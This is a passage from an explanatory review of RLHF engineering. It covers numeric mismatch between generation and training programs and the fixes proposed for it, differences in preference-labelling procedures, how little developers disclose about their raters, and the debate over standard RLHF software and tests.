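One proposed remedy is to change the number format. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the mismatch to BF16, the format that most developers use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.008, while in the older FP16 format it is about 1.001. Switching to FP16, which takes a few lines of code, made their training runs more stable. But FP16 can't represent numbers above about 66,000 or very small ones, so the program has to rescale some values during training. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement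 Learning* (2026) notes that FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch without removing it.

More recent work shows that BF16 can be stable if the two programs round in the same places. For *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), Ke, Cai and Wang trained four Qwen models, and all four collapsed with the default software. Changing where the training program rounded numbers in the part of the model that encodes word positions prevented the collapse in every reported run and slowed the training calculations by at most about 2%.

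The change reduced the average disagreement between the two programs by only 3% to 22% in the three models for which Ke and colleagues measured it. The average disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether a run will collapse. When they kept more precise numbers in a different part of the model, the disagreement increased in two of the three models.

Another approach accepts the disagreement and corrects for it by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the example above, this factor is 1.2. But if vLLM gives a token 0.1% and the training program gives it 5%, the factor is 50, and one token can dominate the update. Most corrections therefore cap the factor or ignore tokens for which it is extreme. TRL applies a cap by default when it generates answers with vLLM. Qi and colleagues estimate that common corrections add about 25% to the computation needed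 for training, because they require an extra calculation for every answer.

The choice of cap also matters. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed cap mainly affects tokens the model was unsure about. They made the cap stricter for tokens the model was confident about, and got the highest average score on five maths tests for each of three models. All three were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The mismatch is worse in these models because a tiny rounding difference can change which parameters they use.

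These studies all trained models on maths problems, and several used the same small set. RLHF answers are usually shorter than long chains of mathematical reasoning, so small differences have less room to build up. The disagreement could matter less for human feedback, but the studies didn't test this.

### How labelling procedures differ

Developers have no common procedure for collecting comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers at once, Anthropic's raters chose between two answers on a scale that did not allow ties, and NVIDIA collected several judgements of each pair of answers for HelpSteer3.

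Some projects score each answer separately and construct the comparison pairs afterwards. Lambert says that UltraFeedback and datasets based on it pair the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. If four answers score 5, 4, 4 and 2, the 5 could be paired with a 4, which it beats narrowly, or with the 2, which it beats clearly. A reward model that learns only which answer won treats both pairs the same way.

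The way a project handles ties also changes the data. If raters must choose even when they have no preference, the reward model can still learn that the answers are about equally good, but it needs more labels to do so. Recording a tie gives the model the same information with less noise, if the training program can use ties. Dropping tied pairs removes the noise but also the evidence that the answers were equally good.

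In Anthropic's early interface, the rater wrote the prompts and chose between two replies at each turn. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so one conversation can produce many comparisons, but a careless early choice affects the rest of the conversation. Having a different person judge the replies might reduce flattery, but Lambert notes that it would make such live conversations impractical.

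Researchers have measured the effects of only some choices, such as Skywork's search and AI tools and Safe RLHF's separate questions about helpfulness and safety. The exact number of levels on a scale may not matter much, since one-level shifts did little harm to Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models.

There is much less evidence on the interface and on who writes the prompt. Lambert says the effect of subtle interface changes on people's behaviour is not well studied. He also cites evidence of prefix bias, in which the opening words of an answer influence the rater's choice too much. A good test would give the same pairs of answers to randomly chosen groups of raters, change one part of the procedure between groups, and train a policy on each group's labels.

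### What developers disclose about their raters

Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many developers publish their models' parameters, and some publish comparisons, but outsiders can't follow the whole process from the instructions to the finished model. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent sets of human comparisons that a developer has released for its models.

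Older projects disclosed some of the missing details. OpenAI published its instructions to InstructGPT's raters and reported how often they agreed. It also released the comparisons from its earlier summarization work, which made Huang and colleagues' reproduction possible. Anthropic released comparisons from its 2022 assistant and described its rating form. Researchers still rely heavily on these datasets and agreement rates, although the models behind them are several generations old.

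Lambert says that even the balance between human and AI preference labels is unknown for the latest models. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a new model's faults come from human raters or an AI judge, or estimate what its labels cost.

Some of the secrecy comes from contracts. Lambert reports that vendors' standard terms often prohibit customers from releasing what they make with the data. Developers may also want to keep expensive comparisons from their competitors. They could still publish summary figures, unless the contract covers those too.

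Published results would be much easier to interpret if developers reported a few figures. Rater agreement should be measured before any filtering, which can inflate it, as it did for HelpSteer2. Readers also need to know what share of pairs the developer discarded. The typical time per comparison and the share of labels produced by AI would help explain both cost and quality. Most of these figures are already in a project's records, and the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would add little to the cost.

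### Should RLHF have a standard?

The best argument for standard software is that differences in code can hide differences between methods or be mistaken for them. If one team runs PPO with a KL penalty and another runs GRPO without one, comparing their policies doesn't show which algorithm is better. With a shared library, both teams would at least start from the same defaults, and everyone would get corrections at the same time.

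Hugging Face argues that the field changes too quickly for its software to have a fixed design. Reward models seemed essential for PPO, but DPO then made them optional. Later methods again used a separate source of reward, often an automatic check instead of a trained model. A library designed around the original reward model would have needed rebuilding twice. Hugging Face also admits that it once standardised too early, when it added a common structure for all the ways of judging a model's output. People hardly used it because it didn't match how they worked.

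TRL's developers therefore keep the code for each method mostly separate, even when this means repeating it almost line for line. This makes it easier to change one method without breaking another, but the developers have to remember to make each correction in every copy. Hugging Face has an interest in defending its own design, but its account of how training methods have changed is accurate.

Shared software can also spread mistakes. TRL, OpenRLHF and verl all divided the PPO loss by the length of the answer, and Zichen Liu and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing the code with the published formula. If every team had used one library with this fault, all their results would have had the same bias, and comparing the results would not have revealed it.

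Standard tests would avoid much of this conflict. One test could give each library the same two answers, one of 10 tokens and one of 100, and check how much weight each token receives. Another could measure how much the generation and training programs differ in the probabilities they assign to the same text. Developers could then keep different designs, as long as they published the test results along with settings such as β, the KL formula and the number format.

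Labelling needs a similar compromise. Raters should get different instructions for a legal assistant than for a companion chatbot, but the developers of both could still report rater agreement, discarded pairs and time per comparison in the same way.
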